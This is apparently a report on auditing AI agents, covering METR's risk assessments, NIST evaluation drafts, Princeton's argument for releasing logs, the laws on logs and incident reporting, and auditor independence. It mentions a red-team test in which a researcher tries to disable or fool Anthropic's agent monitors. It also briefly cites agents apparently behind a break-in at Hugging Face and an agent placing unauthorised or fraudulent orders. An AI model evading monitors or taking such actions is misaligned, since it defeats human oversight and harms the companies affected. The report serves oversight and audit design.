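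METR also counted "noteworthy absences of evidence." As with clean runs, the strength of this evidence depends on how much the companies' monitoring would have caught. To examine this, a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic with access to internal systems. The researcher took the place of an AI model and tried to disable or fool the software that monitors Anthropic's agents. Such a test can reveal misses that a sample of ordinary runs would not, because the tester is looking for the monitor's weak points.

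Periodic assessments of a company also cover agents that are never released to the public, such as the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second such assessment, from August to October 2026.

### NIST's drafts and Princeton's comments

In January 2026, CAISI published NIST AI 800-2, a draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmark evaluations. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* divides the practices into three stages: defining objectives and selecting benchmarks, running the evaluation, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft is written for technical staff at developers, users of AI systems and outside evaluators. It treats releasing logs as an emerging practice.

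Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) argues that releasing logs should be a prerequisite for any serious check of safety or compliance. The Princeton researchers tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. They gave a judge the log of each run and a list of constraints, such as verifying a customer's identity and charging the right amount. The judge quoted the evidence for each violation and rated its severity. On the customer-service benchmark τ-bench, wrong charges and refunds were the most common violations for all models, which could not be learned from the final scores alone.

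A person can check these quotations against the log, but the auditor still has to estimate separately how many violations the judge overlooked.

The Princeton researchers also want evaluators to run each task several times and report how the results vary. Suppose two agents each attempt ten tasks five times, and each fails 10 of its 50 attempts. One fails every attempt at two of the tasks, while the other fails once at each of the ten. A company can avoid giving the first agent the two tasks it fails, but it can't tell when the second will fail. The researchers add that accuracy has risen faster than reliability in recent models, so an auditor shouldn't assume that a higher score means fewer violations.

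In August 2026, NIST published a second draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which deals with assessments more generally. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The draft introduces a four-stage method for designing an assessment. In the assessment, "Events" and "Tools" produce data on "Blocks", which relate to the concepts an organisation wants to measure. An evaluation probe would presumably be a Tool, and compliance with permissions could be one of the concepts.

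NIST designed the framework so that each organisation can adapt it to its own goals. This makes sense for systems as different as a chatbot and a medical scanner, but two companies that follow the framework could still produce results that aren't comparable. NIST accepted comments until 6 October. Neither its announcements of the two drafts nor Princeton's comments mention a required type of probe or log format.

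### What the law requires

The table is current as of December 2026. The European dates come from the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which postponed several duties under the EU AI Act. The Illinois dates come from summaries by the law firm Latham & Watkins and the software distributor Carahsoft, and the New York and California dates come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

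| Law | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and providers must keep the logs | 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring; 2 August 2028 for regulated products, such as medical devices |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers must have an independent audit every year | 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 1 January 2027 |
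| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 53 | Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days | In force since January 2026 |

Only the Californian duty already applies, and none of these laws seems to prescribe a type of probe or a log format.

The EU comes closest to regulating logs. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events that help to identify risks, monitor the system after its sale and monitor its operation. It sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features. These must record, for example, the times of each use and who verified the result. Providers of other high-risk systems have to decide which events are relevant, so it is unclear whether a trace with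 OpenTelemetry's default settings, which omits the arguments of tool calls, would be enough.

The purchasing agent would probably not be a high-risk system, while an agent that screens job applicants probably would. Systems on the market before the new dates are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, so an auditor who came once a year could find that the provider had lawfully deleted half of the year's logs.

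Technical standards may fill some of the gaps. Adam Leon Smith's *Two standards, one architecture* reported in June 2026 that an international standard on AI logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that a European one, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* notes that the international standard includes an information model for logged events, which could make logs from different systems easier to compare.

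The Illinois audit checks whether a developer complies with its own published safety framework. Probe results would matter most where the developer has promised something in the framework that a probe can test, such as monitoring all internal agents. Without such a promise, an auditor could probably confirm full compliance without reading any logs. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* mentions rules on the auditor's access and on keeping records, so the law may help an auditor who asks for logs.

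Incident reports depend on what a developer notices. In Illinois, the 72-hour reporting deadline starts when the developer learns of the incident. Nine days after the break-in at Hugging Face began, OpenAI concluded that its agents were probably responsible, and a deadline like Illinois's would have started only then. This gives developers little reason to look harder for incidents. The state laws also cover only the most serious dangers from frontier models, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, so they would not cover an unauthorised order for office paper.

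### Who may read the logs

Public logs let anyone repeat an auditor's work and find what the auditor missed. Kirgis and colleagues note that the leaderboards for SWE-bench, SWE-bench Pro and Terminal-Bench have begun to publish logs alongside scores. The case for publishing logs is strongest for benchmarks like these, because their logs contain no real customer data, but published solutions can end up in the training data of later models.

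The purchasing agent's logs would contain suppliers' prices and employees' names, and a security agent's logs could contain working attacks. Companies have good reasons to keep such material from competitors and criminals, but a company could also use those reasons to hide a failure. Giving auditors controlled access, as Kirgis and colleagues recommend, is probably the best compromise. The public then has to trust the auditor, so what the auditor can publish matters. The rubric, the judge's error rates and the number of runs without a complete log rarely need to be secret. The company could also deposit a hash of the full set of logs with an outside party, so that a court or a second auditor could check whether the logs had been changed.

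Carelessly removing names can make an audit impossible. If the company replaces every name with "[person]", the auditor can't tell whether the account that placed an order also approved it. Giving each account its own pseudonym keeps this information and hides people's identities, although someone who knows the company may be able to guess them.

### Auditors who depend on the company

METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, but it does accept free model access and computing from the companies it assesses. It evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the text. METR says this review, which both sides understood as a check for confidential information, didn't change its conclusions. It also says OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on unpublished information, so the evaluation "shouldn't be interpreted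 as robust formal oversight".

Auditors that depend on a company for access can still criticize it publicly. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR used unpublished material from Anthropic and found that the company's report did not adequately support its conclusion. We can't infer from this one review how often auditors soften a finding to keep their access, because outsiders never learn of those cases.

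Illinois will bar auditors from having a financial interest in the developer. But the developer still chooses and hires the auditor, and an auditor who wants to be rehired next year has a reason to be lenient. A regulator could reduce this problem by assigning auditors or limiting how many years in a row they may serve, but the replacements might know less about the systems. The supply of experts is already a concern, and MultiState notes that the field has roughly a year and a half to build the expertise the law requires.

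### When a precise record measures the wrong thing

An audit trail can be complete, tamper-proof and easy to search even when the agent is doing harm. For example, a purchasing agent might send a hundred orders of €400 each to a fraudulent supplier. If every order was within the agent's permissions and every log matched the database, an auditor would find no breach.

The International Network also warns that automated grading can lead evaluators to measure what is easy to score automatically instead of what they care about. Breaches of a permission list are easy to count, but recognising a bad supplier takes knowledge of the business. A report with thousands of checked runs and a bound of 0.125% may look like evidence that the agent is safe, even though nobody tested whether its permitted actions were harmful.

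The number of failures is also a poor measure of how severe they are. The Princeton researchers point out that in safety-critical engineering, a system with rare catastrophic failures may be less acceptable than one with frequent harmless ones. They recommend reporting the worst outcomes and the spread of severity along with the average.

Complete records are still worth keeping. If the company later discovers the fraud, it can use a complete log to find which orders to cancel and which document led the agent to the supplier. Its auditor could then add a check of new suppliers to the next audit.
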